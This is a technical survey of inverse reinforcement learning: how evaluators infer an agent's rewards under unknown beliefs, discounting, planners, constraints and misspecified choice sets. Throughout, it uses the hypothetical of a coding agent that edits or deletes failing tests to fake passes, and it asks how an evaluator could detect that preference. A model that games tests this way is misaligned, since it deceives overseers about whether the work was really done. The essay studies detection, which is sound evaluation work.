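An evaluator who needs several environments benefits from choosing them well. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an evaluator who picks each environment after seeing what the agent did in the earlier ones. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and that rewards depend only on states.

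Some ambiguity will remain whatever the evaluator does, because doubling all the rewards, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change what an optimal agent does in any environment. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational unidentifiability and regard it as harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents. They also set aside the reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour. They call any other ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, because a suitable experiment can remove it.

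Their first method is for an evaluator who can make any action lead to any state. It begins with a knockout tournament to find the agent's best and worst states. The evaluator pairs up the states, and for each pair the agent chooses whether to stay in its current state or move to the other. One environment can hold all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates.

The evaluator then measures every other state against these two. Suppose a coding agent's best state is "program repaired", which is set to 1, and its worst is "task abandoned", which is set to 0. To find the value of "test faked", the evaluator lets the agent choose between staying with the faked test and taking a gamble that leads to a repaired program with probability 0.5 and to an abandoned task otherwise. If the agent takes the gamble, the faked test is worth at most 0.5, and the evaluator next offers a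 gamble with a 0.25 probability of a repaired program. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers narrow it to less than 0.01.

The evaluator can run these searches for all states in parallel, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, about 27 environments are enough.

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic that an evaluator could rearrange an agent's world so freely, so their second method works with a fixed collection of possible environments. After each observation, a set of reward functions remains consistent with the agent's behaviour so far. The method then selects the environment whose least informative possible result would rule out the most of these functions. This greedy strategy looks only one step ahead, but it comes close to the best possible strategy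 if it can use more environments by a logarithmic factor.

They tested it in simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The evaluator could move the walls but not the rewards. After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square was 0.27 with the greedy method and 0.97 with the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The greedy method reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5 even for the best maze and settings they found.

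Watching an agent in a single maze can miss one of its goals entirely. In one illustration, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might also get a smaller reward from a square y, and pass through y whenever that doesn't lengthen its path. The agent goes to y instead only when new walls make x far away and y close. An evaluator who has only seen a coding agent try to pass a test should likewise make passing difficult and some other suspected goal easy to reach.

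### Beliefs and discounting as further unknowns

Swapping the rooms helps only if the agent notices the swap. An agent that wants room X but believes door 1 still leads there behaves exactly like one that enjoys using door 1, so the evaluator has to infer the agent's beliefs along with its reward.

Econometricians have worked on this larger problem for decades, often to predict the effect of a policy that nobody has tried. For example, Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had changed too little for past data to show directly what a cut would do, so the researchers inferred car owners' preferences and simulated their choices under other tax rates.

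A policy is not enough to determine the reward, the discount factor and the beliefs together, because there are far more unknowns than observations. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 rewards, 450 independent transition probabilities and one discount factor, but the policy gives only 40 independent action probabilities. In the doors example, an agent that takes door 1 in 71% of runs may value room X at 1 and discount by 0.9. It may instead value room X at 2 and discount by 0.45, or value it at 2, discount by 0.9, and believe that door 1 leads there 75% of the time and door 2 leads there 25% of the time.

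Rawat and Rust describe the restrictions that econometricians add to get a single answer. One is rational expectations, which lets the researcher estimate the transition law from data and treat the agent's beliefs as known. Researchers often fix the discount factor in advance, although they can sometimes estimate it if they restrict the rewards. These restrictions still leave one unknown number per state, so researchers choose an "anchor action" in each state and assume they know its reward.

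Rawat and Rust warn that the anchor is "far from innocuous". In the example with the doors, the agent can do only one thing in a room, so that has to be the anchor action. If the researcher sets its reward to zero, as one might do by default, they assume that being in room X is worth nothing. The method then assigns a reward of 0.9 to using door 1. This fits the data perfectly, but it predicts the wrong door after the swap if the agent wanted to be in room X.

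When researchers are fairly sure of the reward, they can instead use behaviour to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who plausibly want to win the game. With the reward set to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can infer from the directions in which players serve how they think each serve affects their chances. Such cases are harder to find for AI agents. Developers may know the reward they used in training, but the agent may not have learned the preferences that the reward was meant to teach. However, an evaluator can reduce the uncertainty about an agent's beliefs by telling it where each door leads and checking how it responds.

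Rawat and Rust cite results showing that certain changes in behaviour can be predicted even when the reward remains partly unknown. Suppose the agent gets an additional reward of 1 for using door 2, while the rooms and everything else about the agent stay the same. Under both of the original hypotheses, door 1 is still worth 0.9 and door 2 is now worth 1, so both predict that the agent takes door 1 in about 48% of runs. An evaluator who only wants to know how the agent would respond to a known bonus or penalty may therefore not need to know whether it likes the door or the room. Predicting how the agent would respond to a change in what its actions lead to does require the right reward function.

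### Agents that do not discount exponentially

The results so far assume exponential discounting, in which the discount factor is the same at every step. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps ahead by 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, work out what an observer can infer from the behaviour of such agents about their rewards.

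They give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership, worth −1, then exercise, worth −16, and then enjoy a benefit worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only form that never causes such a reversal.

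The person's behaviour depends on how they deal with the reversal. A "resolute" agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A "naïve" agent plans afresh at every step without expecting to change its mind, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A "sophisticated" agent foresees that it would go home and doesn't buy. All three have the same reward function and discount in the same way. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would find the naïve agent's behaviour puzzling, and might conclude that it values buying a membership for its own sake.

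Even an observer who knows exactly how the agent discounts and plans may be unable to identify its reward uniquely from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that, for naïve and sophisticated agents with softmax noise, behaviour determines the reward only up to a version of potential shaping adapted to the agent's own discounting. The shaping terms cancel for that agent but can affect the behaviour of one that discounts differently.

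The door example shows the problem even with two exponential discounters. Suppose using door 2 gives a reward of 0.7. At a discount factor of 0.9, door 1 is the better choice whether the agent wants room X or likes door 1 itself. At a discount factor of 0.5, room X is worth only 0.5 to an agent in the hall, so an agent that wants room X should switch to door 2, while one that likes door 1 should keep using it.

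Skalse and Abate consider environments in which every run ends within a fixed number of steps and the agent's actions affect where it goes before the end. They prove that in any such environment, for every reward function there is another that leads to the same behaviour in the observed agent but to different optimal behaviour under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the observed agent's discounting and exponential discounting give the same weight to a reward one step ahead. Observing people in one environment is therefore not enough to work out what they would do if they stopped changing their minds. The same caution seems sensible for a language model acting as an agent, since it has no explicit discount factor and need not behave as if it had one.

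### Separating the planner from the reward

Each of these methods assumes a rule that maps the agent's reward to its behaviour, such as optimal choice, softmax choice or naïve planning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing the rule. They have humans in mind, but the argument applies to any agent.

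A planner is a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. The observer sees only the policy π, so any pair of planner and reward with p(R) = π fits the observations. Such a pair exists for every reward function, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns π.

A reversed pair also fits. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p does with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

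$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

A coding agent that always makes honest repairs may prefer honest repairs and plan well, or it may prefer faked test passes and plan so badly that it always does what serves this preference least.

Observing the agent in more tasks doesn't help distinguish R from −R, because the planner p with reward R and the reversed planner with reward −R produce the same behaviour in every environment. The theorem about two environments avoids this problem only because it assumes that the agent follows the softmax rule.

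A preference for simpler explanations gives little reason to reject the reversed pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and the reversed pair adds only two minus signs to the program for the true pair. The pair whose planner ignores the reward is hardly more complicated. Its program can be the one for the true pair plus two instructions, one to run the planner on the reward and one to always return the resulting policy. This pair can therefore never be much more complex than the true one, however many tasks the policy covers.

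They also argue that the pair people would find reasonable is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of those people's preferences would have to include numbers for all such effects. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. The rest depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few symbols.

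Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observers need what they call normative assumptions about what counts as roughly rational and which rewards are likely. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak ones will be enough when combined with sufficient data.

The choice between the pairs makes no practical difference as long as the agent's planner stays the same, since they predict the same behaviour in every environment. It can matter if the planner changes. Suppose a developer gives the coding agent more time to reason, and that more reasoning brings an agent closer to what it wants. An agent that prefers honest repairs should then keep making them, while one that prefers faked passes and has been planning badly should start to fake them. The assumption that reasoning helps an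 agent get what it wants is itself normative, because a reversed planner could use the extra time to serve its preferences even worse. But it is hard to see how anyone could talk about an agent's preferences without that assumption.

The argument concerns only what can be inferred from the agent's policy, but developers can also inspect its program, which may help. Asking the agent what it wants doesn't provide outside evidence, because its answers are part of its policy and a reversed planner would give the same ones. Finding a component inside the model that scores possible plans, and showing that the agent carries out the highest-scoring one, would be stronger evidence.

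Evaluators can also estimate the planner in a setting where the reward is fairly certain, such as a game in which the agent has every reason to maximise its score, and then use the same planner to interpret its other choices. Armstrong and Mindermann mention similar early work, which started from a planner close to the softmax rule and adjusted it to fit an agent that made systematic mistakes. Reusing the planner assumes that the agent plans in much the same way in both settings, but a coding agent that plays chess well may still be bad at predicting whether somebody will check its edits.

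## When a binding constraint looks like a preference

A coding agent that edits the test in 75% of runs and repairs the program in the rest seems to like editing somewhat more than repair. Under the softmax rule at temperature 1, the difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.10. But if a cap limits editing to 75% of runs, the agent may like editing far more than that. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what an observer can learn about the reward function of an agent under such constraints. They model the agent's problem as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected costs under set thresholds.

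### The price of a constraint

Every constrained agent of this kind has an unconstrained counterpart that behaves in exactly the same way. Write r for the agent's reward function and Ψ for its cost functions c₁, …, cₙ, one column for each constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that there are prices ξ*, none of them negative, such that an agent maximising r under the constraints chooses the same policy as an agent with no constraints and the reward

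$$r - \Psi \xi^*.$$

For action a in state s, this means r(s,a) minus each constrained quantity cᵢ(s,a) times its Lagrange multiplier, where the multipliers are those that solve the constrained problem.

The result requires that at least one policy stay strictly within every threshold and that the agent's noise leave it with a single best policy, as softmax noise does. An agent without noise doesn't meet the second condition because, as in the earlier example with a price of 4, its counterpart is indifferent between all editing rates. A steady 75% would therefore suggest that something limits the agent if it is known to have no noise, but not if it is a softmax agent, which mixes its actions even without a limit.

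Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate the problem with a softmax agent that has one state and two actions, worth 0 and 2, which could be repair and editing in the coding example. At temperature 1 and without a cap, the agent would edit in 88% of runs. If editing is capped at 75% of runs, its best policy is to edit in exactly 75%. An observer who doesn't know about the cap infers a reward gap of 1.10 instead of 2, and the cap accounts for the difference of 0.90.

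If the developer then removes the cap, the agent starts editing in 88% of runs, while the observer's inferred reward predicts that the rate will stay at 75%.

Knowing about the cap isn't enough to recover the true gap, because every gap of at least 1.10 fits the original behaviour. An agent with a gap of 5 would also edit in 75% of runs under the cap, although it would edit in 99.3% without the cap. The cap's Lagrange multiplier would then be 3.90. At a gap of exactly 1.10, the multiplier is zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour still call the cap "active" because the editing rate equals the threshold, but the cap isn't binding, since the agent would behave the same way without it.

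Ignoring a cap on editing can make an agent seem less keen on editing than it is, but never more, because a cap can only reduce how much the agent edits. An evaluator who knows of the cap can therefore report 1.10 as a lower bound.

The cap's effect on the inferred reward also depends on the mix of tasks that the cap is averaged over. If half of the tasks have no test that the agent could edit, editing in 88% of the others gives an average of only 44%, so the cap no longer binds. The supposedly equivalent agent with a gap of 1.10 would still edit in 75% of the runs where it can. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it trivial to guarantee that an inferred reward carries over to runs with different starting states, but that guarantee concerns agents without such caps. When an inferred reward includes the effect of an average cap, changing only the mix of starting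 tasks can make its predictions wrong.

### The rewards that fit constrained behaviour

For a softmax agent without constraints, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping, the adjustment by one free number per state that leaves behaviour unchanged. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show what constraints add to this. In the notation used earlier for Cao and colleagues' result, the reward functions that produce a policy π under the constraints are exactly those of the form

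$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s') + \sum_{i \text{ active}} \xi_i\, c_i(s,a), \qquad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

Each v(s) can be any number, and each ξᵢ can be any number from zero upwards. The last sum includes only active constraints, because ξᵢ is zero for any constraint that the agent meets with room to spare. Each active constraint therefore adds a direction in which the reward can grow without changing the agent's behaviour. In the earlier example with 10 states and 5 actions, a single active cap adds an eleventh unknown, with no upper limit, to the 10 values v(s).

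When a cap binds, an agent may value the capped actions more than its behaviour suggests, but apart from any reward shaping, the extra value must be proportional to how much each action counts towards the cap. Suppose a cap counts each edit to a test as 1 and each deletion as 3. If edits are worth 2 more to the agent than its behaviour suggests, deletions must be worth 6 more. If only edits were worth more, the agent would shift from deletions to edits within the same cap, and the observer would see the change.

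More data doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate how many recorded runs are enough to infer a reward whose best policy is nearly as good as the agent's own. Take a reward built from 20 features with values between −1 and 1, and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. By their calculation, about 21,000 runs are enough to keep the loss to at most 0.1 per step with 95% confidence. But this guarantee applies only under the original constraints, where all the rewards in the formula above lead to the same behaviour.

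Probabilities can't fall below zero, and this limit can cause the same problem as a cap. A softmax agent never reaches it, but under other models of noise an agent can drop an action altogether. One of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples has no cap and the actions are again worth 0 and 2, but the agent incurs a penalty of half the sum of its squared probabilities, which discourages it from relying on one action. It still takes the second action every time, as it would with any gap of 1 or more. Even without a cap, then, an observer can recover rewards up to potential shaping only under certain assumptions about noise. If a coding agent never edits a test, the softmax rule implies a finite reward gap too large to measure, while the penalty model allows any gap above a certain size.

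### When an inferred reward carries over

An evaluator may want to use a reward inferred under one transition law and one set of thresholds to predict behaviour under others. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask when these predictions are correct for every threshold and every transition law close to the original. Assuming that the agent's noise gives every action some probability, they prove that this happens if and only if the observed behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. Behaviour never determines the reward this closely if the evaluator allows any reward function and there is more than one state, because adding a shaping term changes the reward without changing the behaviour. The theorem concerns exactly correct predictions, so it doesn't imply that a small change in the transition law causes a large error.

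If only the thresholds change, the evaluator needs to know less, because shaping doesn't affect which permitted policy is best. But the evaluator still has to determine the prices.

Folding the constraints into the reward and using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is simpler, but *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trade-off between this simplicity and how well the result generalises. Separating the constraints from the reward afterwards is also hard. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that turning an inferred reward back into a constraint requires the optimal Lagrange multiplier, and finding that is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem.

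Another way to recover the reward is to restrict the possible reward functions in advance. Suppose the evaluator assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = Φw, where each column of Φ is a feature and w contains the unknown weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that exactly one such reward fits the behaviour if

$$\text{rank}\,[\Phi, \Xi] = \text{rank}\,\Phi + \text{rank}\,\Xi, \qquad \Xi = [E - \beta P,\; \Psi].$$

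P is the transition law written as a matrix, and E copies each state's number to every action in that state, so the columns of E − βP generate all the shaping terms. The condition means that no nonzero combination of features equals a combination of shaping terms and costs. An evaluator who knows the transition law and the cost functions can check the condition before observing the agent.

For example, suppose a coding agent can repair the program, edit the test or ask a person, and a cap limits editing to 10% of runs. The evaluator assumes that the agent cares only about whether the tests pass, so the single feature is 1 for repairing and editing, which both make them pass, and 0 for asking. With one state, shaping adds the same number to all three actions, and the cost function is 1 for editing and 0 otherwise. Any combination of shaping and cost gives repairing and asking the same value,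 but the feature gives them different values, so the rank condition holds.

Suppose the agent repairs in 79% of runs, edits in 10% and asks in 11%. An observer who ignored the cap would conclude that the agent values editing about 2.1 less than repair. But the cap doesn't affect the odds between repair and asking, which imply that a pass is worth about 2. If the agent cares only about passes, removing the cap should make it edit and repair equally often, each in about 47% of runs.

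This prediction depends entirely on the assumption that the agent doesn't mind how it gets a pass. To test that assumption, the evaluator would add a feature for the act of editing, but that feature is identical to the cost function, so the rank condition fails. The evaluator therefore can't use behaviour under a binding cap on editing to learn how much the agent likes or dislikes editing for its own sake. In the two-action example, no feature meets the condition, because every possible reward function is already a constant plus a multiple of the cost.

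### The gridworld comparison

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested these results in a simulated grid of 36 cells. The agent could move in four directions, with a 10% chance of landing in a random neighbouring cell instead. Two cells gave a reward of 0.5 per step and the others gave none. The agent could spend at most 2% of its time in each of two restricted areas, with later steps counting for less.

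The researchers inferred the agent's reward from its exact behaviour, both with and without taking the limits into account. They let the inferred function assign rewards either to only the 20 boundary cells, which satisfied the rank condition, or to all 36 cells, which did not. They then computed the best policy for each inferred reward and measured its loss under the true reward, including the agent's bonus for random choice.

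| Limits during inference | Cells that could have a reward | Loss with limits | Loss without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken into account | 20 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Taken into account | 36 | almost 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignored | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignored | 36 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

When the inference ignored the limits, allowing rewards in all cells fit the constrained behaviour better but led to a larger loss after the researchers removed the limits. A plausible reason is that the more flexible function could imitate the limits by assigning low rewards to the restricted areas, so the agent kept avoiding those areas when it no longer had to. A close fit to constrained behaviour is therefore poor evidence that an inferred reward will work without the constraints. Failing the rank condition did little harm as long as the inference accounted for the limits, though this evidence comes from only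 one small environment.

A second comparison used between 10 and 10,000 recorded runs. The inferred rewards were much closer to the true ones when the method favoured reward functions with few non-zero values, whether or not it took the limits into account. This bias happened to suit an environment where only two cells had a reward. An evaluator of a coding agent would need an independent reason to expect that the agent cares about only a few things.

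### Rank conditions and limited data

The rank condition either holds or fails, which can mislead an evaluator who knows the agent's policy only approximately. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show this for a similar condition on observing agents under two transition laws. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for being in one of two states. Its actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and very little in the second, so it behaves almost at random in both. The exact opposite of its reward function fits this behaviour nearly as well, even though the rank condition holds. In a third environment where actions matter, the opposite reward leads to poor behaviour.

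They therefore propose measuring the difference between the two transition laws using the principal angles between their sets of shaping terms. If the angles are small, a shaping term under one law is nearly a shaping term under the other, so observing both laws adds little.

The same caution seems to apply to caps. Suppose repair makes the tests pass only 1% of the time, while editing always does. The "pass" feature is then 0.01 for repair, 1 for editing and 0 for asking, which is almost the same as the cost function. The rank condition still holds, but the evaluator has to infer the value of a pass from the choice between repair and asking. If a pass is worth 2, repair is worth only 0.02 more than asking, so the agent chooses repair in 50.5% of the runs in which it doesn't edit. The evaluator would need about 40,000 such runs to distinguish this from an even split at two standard errors.

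### Moving the threshold

A more direct way to find out whether a cap is holding an agent back is to loosen it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest learning from several agents with different transition laws and constraints as a direction for future work. In the two-action example, an agent with a true reward gap of 2 would respond to different caps as follows:

| Cap on editing | Editing rate | Reward gaps that fit |
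|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 or more |
| 75% | 75% | 1.10 or more |
| 80% | 80% | 1.39 or more |
| 90% | 88% | 2 |
| None | 88% | 2 |

Loosening the cap from 75% to 80% shows that it was binding but only raises the lower bound on the gap. The evaluator should keep loosening the cap until the agent stops short of the new threshold. At that point the cap no longer affects the agent's choice, so the evaluator can determine the gap from the editing rate.

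If the agent still edits in 75% of runs after the cap rises to 90%, it may have a gap of 1.10, or it may not have responded to the new cap. Lowering the cap to 50% can help distinguish these explanations. Any agent with a gap of at least 1.10 should then edit in 50% of runs, so the result adds no information about the agent's reward, but it shows whether the agent adjusts to the cap. If the agent drops to 50% and then returns only to 75% when the cap rises to 90%, a gap of 1.10 is the better explanation.

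Changing the cap to see whether the agent's behavior changes doesn't work on a finished model if the cap applied only during training. The model has already learned its policy, so it will keep editing in 75% of runs whether the cap or the reward led it to do so. The evaluator could train a new model from the same starting point with a looser cap, but this is expensive. The new model can show what the training process rewards, but the original may by now prefer to edit in only 75% of runs. Changing the cap is more useful when the agent takes it into account while working, for example because its instructions include a limit on edits.

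If the runtime enforces the cap by blocking edits and the agent's learning rule ignores overrides, a log of attempts may already show a rate of 88%, so the evaluator may not need to move the threshold.

Two caps can hide each other's effects, just as a read-only file can hide the effect of the agent not knowing about the file. If one cap limits edits to test files to 75% of runs and another sets the same limit for anything in the test directory, the evaluator has to loosen both together to see their effect.

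When a cap barely binds, its effect is hard to detect. For a gap of 2, the agent would edit in 75% of runs with the cap and 88% without it, and about 70 runs in each condition are enough for that difference to reach two standard errors. For a gap of 1.2, the agent would edit in 76.9% of runs without the cap, and the evaluator would need more than 4,000 runs in each condition.

A looser cap, like the flag in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, may also change the agent's beliefs, in this case about how much the user minds edits. To test for this, the evaluator could tell the agent that the caps are chosen at random and check whether the increase is the same.

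Even a successful test doesn't show whether the agent values the edit itself or the pass that follows, so the evaluator still has to vary what editing leads to. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) describes a method for choosing environments that differ in this way. The method first observes the agent in each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, which is needed to identify the informative environments. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, this took up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with.

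Villin and colleagues vary the transition law, not the thresholds, but an evaluator who can loosen several caps has a similar problem. How informative it is to loosen a cap depends on whether that cap binds, which depends on the reward the evaluator is trying to infer. It therefore seems sensible to remove all the caps at once first, where that is safe, and to restore them one at a time only if the agent's behaviour changes.

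## When the evaluator has the wrong list of options

Even after a cap is gone, an evaluator needs a correct list of the agent's options to interpret its choices. With a wrong list, the evaluator can confidently draw false conclusions about an agent that chose sensibly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) analyses this error.

Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plain pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that thinks she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts. Freedman and colleagues use "choice set" for the options a person actually chooses among, so the shopper's choice set contains only the flashy pack.

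Suppose the observer starts with a probability P(r) for each possible reward function r and assumes that the shopper follows the softmax rule. After she picks option c from what the observer takes to be the choice set C, the updated probability is

$$P(r \mid c, C) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{r(c)/\sigma}}{\sum_{b \in C} e^{r(b)/\sigma}} \; P(r).$$

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely: the flashy pack is worth 2 more to her than the plain one, or it is worth 2 less. At temperature 1, an observer who thinks she saw both packs expects her to buy the flashy one 88% of the time under the first hypothesis and 12% under the second. Her purchase therefore raises this observer's belief in the first hypothesis from 50% to 88%. An observer who knows that she saw only one pack learns nothing, because the fraction in the formula equals 1 under both hypotheses. The gap widens with more data. After three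 purchases, the first observer is 99.8% sure that she prefers the flashy pack, while the second is still at 50%.

An observer can also be unsure which packs the shopper noticed. If there is an even chance that she noticed both, one purchase raises the belief that she prefers the flashy one to 63%. But if she either always or never notices the plain pack, ten flashy purchases in a row lower the belief to 56%. A shopper who knew about both packs and preferred the flashy one would still buy the plain one about once in eight trips, so a long run of flashy purchases suggests that she has never seen the plain pack. In 1977, the econometrician Charles Manski gave this kind of calculation a general form. It multiplies the probability of each set of options the person might be considering by the probability of the choice from that set, then adds up the results.

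### Five kinds of error

Freedman and colleagues classify errors by how the observer's list differs from the real choice set, and by whether the best option on either list was really open to the person. They leave out cases where the person picks something that isn't on the observer's list. In those cases, the observer would know the list was wrong and could fall back on some safe behaviour.

They tested the remaining five kinds of error in simulations on four grids of 20 by 20 squares. A simulated person showed a robot the best path on their list of options. The person cared about reaching a goal, about lava along the way and about the number of steps. The robot was given the value of the goal and had to infer the rest. For each kind of error, the researchers drew six random pairs of lists per grid, for a total of 24 cases. They measured the robot's regret, which is the true reward it lost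 by learning from the wrong list instead of the right one.

| Observer's list | Who has the best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | both | 0.04 |
| Too long | both | −0.04 |
| Some options missing, some added | both | −0.001 |
| Too long | only the observer's list | 0.23 |
| Some options missing, some added | only the observer's list | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong list often changed the robot's beliefs too little to change its path. The mean of 2.06 in the last row depends heavily on a few bad cases, and one with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of it.

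In one of those bad cases, the person could choose only between two poor paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list included that path but not the other poor one, and every other path on the list was shorter and had less lava. Because the person had taken the worst path on its list, the robot inferred that they wanted long walks through lava.

A coding agent could mislead an evaluator in the same way. Suppose the program file is read-only and nobody is available to answer questions, so the agent can only edit the failing test or delete the whole test suite. It edits the test because it considers that less bad. An evaluator who thinks the agent could have repaired the program or asked a person, and who doesn't know that it could have deleted the suite, will infer that it prefers editing the test to repairing the program or asking.

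Freedman and colleagues say that this complete reversal can happen only when the observer's list both omits real options and includes ones the person didn't have. If the list only adds options, it still contains whatever the person rejected, so something on it ranks below the chosen option. But they note that this reasoning requires the person to have had more than one option. The peanut shopper had only one, and it was the worse of the two packs on the robot's list.

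### When errors cancel

The means in the first two rows, 0.04 and −0.04, are equal and opposite, as a result proved by Freedman and colleagues explains. If the person would choose the same option from either list, and each pair of lists is equally likely to occur in either order, then swapping the lists turns a loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero. Both conditions hold for the first two rows taken together, because the best option is on both lists and swapping a list that is too short with the real one makes it too long. The same argument covers the third row, where the mean was −0.001.

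A wrong list can produce a gain because the right list gives the robot only limited evidence. If the robot wrongly believes that the person turned down another option, and the person would have turned it down, the robot ends up closer to the truth by luck. The theorem is about averages over such cases, so an evaluator who has one agent and one wrong list can't rely on it. Real errors are also unlikely to be symmetric, because people overlook options for reasons such as dull packaging.

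Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list, since that makes the worst kind of error less likely. They also read the second row as a sign that an overly long list tends to help. But with 24 cases and a standard deviation of 0.49, a mean of −0.04 is indistinguishable from zero, and in the peanut example a list that is too long does harm.

Only one of the experiments tested a realistic bias. On a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people may take "goal" to mean "end". The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and also considered a path that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava. The person had to demonstrate a long path through some lava, and the robot took this as a rejection of the lava-free path. That one extra path on the robot's list led to a regret of 0.666. The result comes from one grid and one pair of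 lists, so it shows that a small error can do real damage, but not how often it does.

### Inferring what the agent noticed

Economists use a term from marketing research, the consideration set, for the options a person pays attention to. In *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, Caplin (2016) points out that standard choice data don't separate utilities from perception. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) work out when choices alone can be used to separate the two.

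Without further assumptions they never can. Someone may have picked an option because they overlooked everything else, so any choices fit any ranking. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore assume that removing an option the person hadn't noticed doesn't change what else they notice. If Γ(S) is the set of options the person considers when the menu is S, this means

$$\Gamma(S) = \Gamma(S \setminus x) \quad \text{whenever } x \notin \Gamma(S).$$

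A rule Γ with this property is called an attention filter. Someone who looks only at the first page of search results has one, because removing a result from page two leaves page one unchanged. The assumption can fail for a shopper who notices more products on a less crowded shelf. It might also fail for a coding agent that reads a shorter list of tools more carefully.

The assumption lets the evaluator learn from a change in the agent's choice. Suppose the coding agent repairs the program when it can repair, edit or ask, but asks when the evaluator removes the option to edit. If the agent hadn't noticed that it could edit, removing that option would have left it considering the same options, and it would still have repaired the program. So it had noticed that it could edit, and since it repaired the program anyway, it ranks repairing above editing. The ordinary theory of revealed preference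 only classifies this pair of choices as a violation of the weak axiom.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which picks repair over editing, editing over asking, and asking over repair, also picks repair from all three. No single ranking fits these choices if the agent always notices every option, but at least two fit if it doesn't. It may rank asking first, then repair, then editing, and overlook asking whenever editing is on the menu. Or it may rank repair first, then editing, then asking, and overlook repair only when asking is the sole alternative. The evaluator can't tell which account is true, but both put repair above editing. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the rule about changes of mind, together with transitivity, gives every comparison on which all possible accounts agree.

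Once the evaluator knows how the agent ranks two options, it can also use that ranking to identify what the agent missed. If the agent ranks repair above editing but chooses editing from another menu that includes repair, it must have overlooked repair there.

A supermarket example from the same paper shows how a more direct reading of choices can get a preference backwards. A customer ranks four products t, x, z, y, from best to worst, but only ever visits the first aisle, which holds two products. The shop puts y and z there whenever it has them, never puts x and y in the same aisle because both come in big boxes, and adds t only if there is still room. The customer never buys x while y is in stock, and buys y when only those two are available. A direct reading of these choices, like one well-known criterion for judging people's welfare, concludes that y suits her better than x, although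 she prefers x. Her other choices reveal this preference. With all four products in stock she buys z, when y runs out she buys x, and when z runs out as well she buys t. The first change reveals that she prefers z to y, and the second that she prefers x to z, so she must prefer x to y.

If an agent's choices are perfectly consistent, removing an option it didn't choose never changes its choice. The evaluator then can't use this approach to tell whether the agent weighed every option or noticed only the one it took.

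An agent's choice may also change for other reasons. Masatlioglu and colleagues make an exception for menus that carry information, as in Sen's example of the host who offers tea or cocaine. If the agent infers something about what the user wants from the removal of the edit option, it may switch from repairing to asking even if it never considered editing. Their theory also assumes that an agent always makes the same choice from the same menu. A noisy agent may switch by chance, so the evaluator has to present each menu many times.

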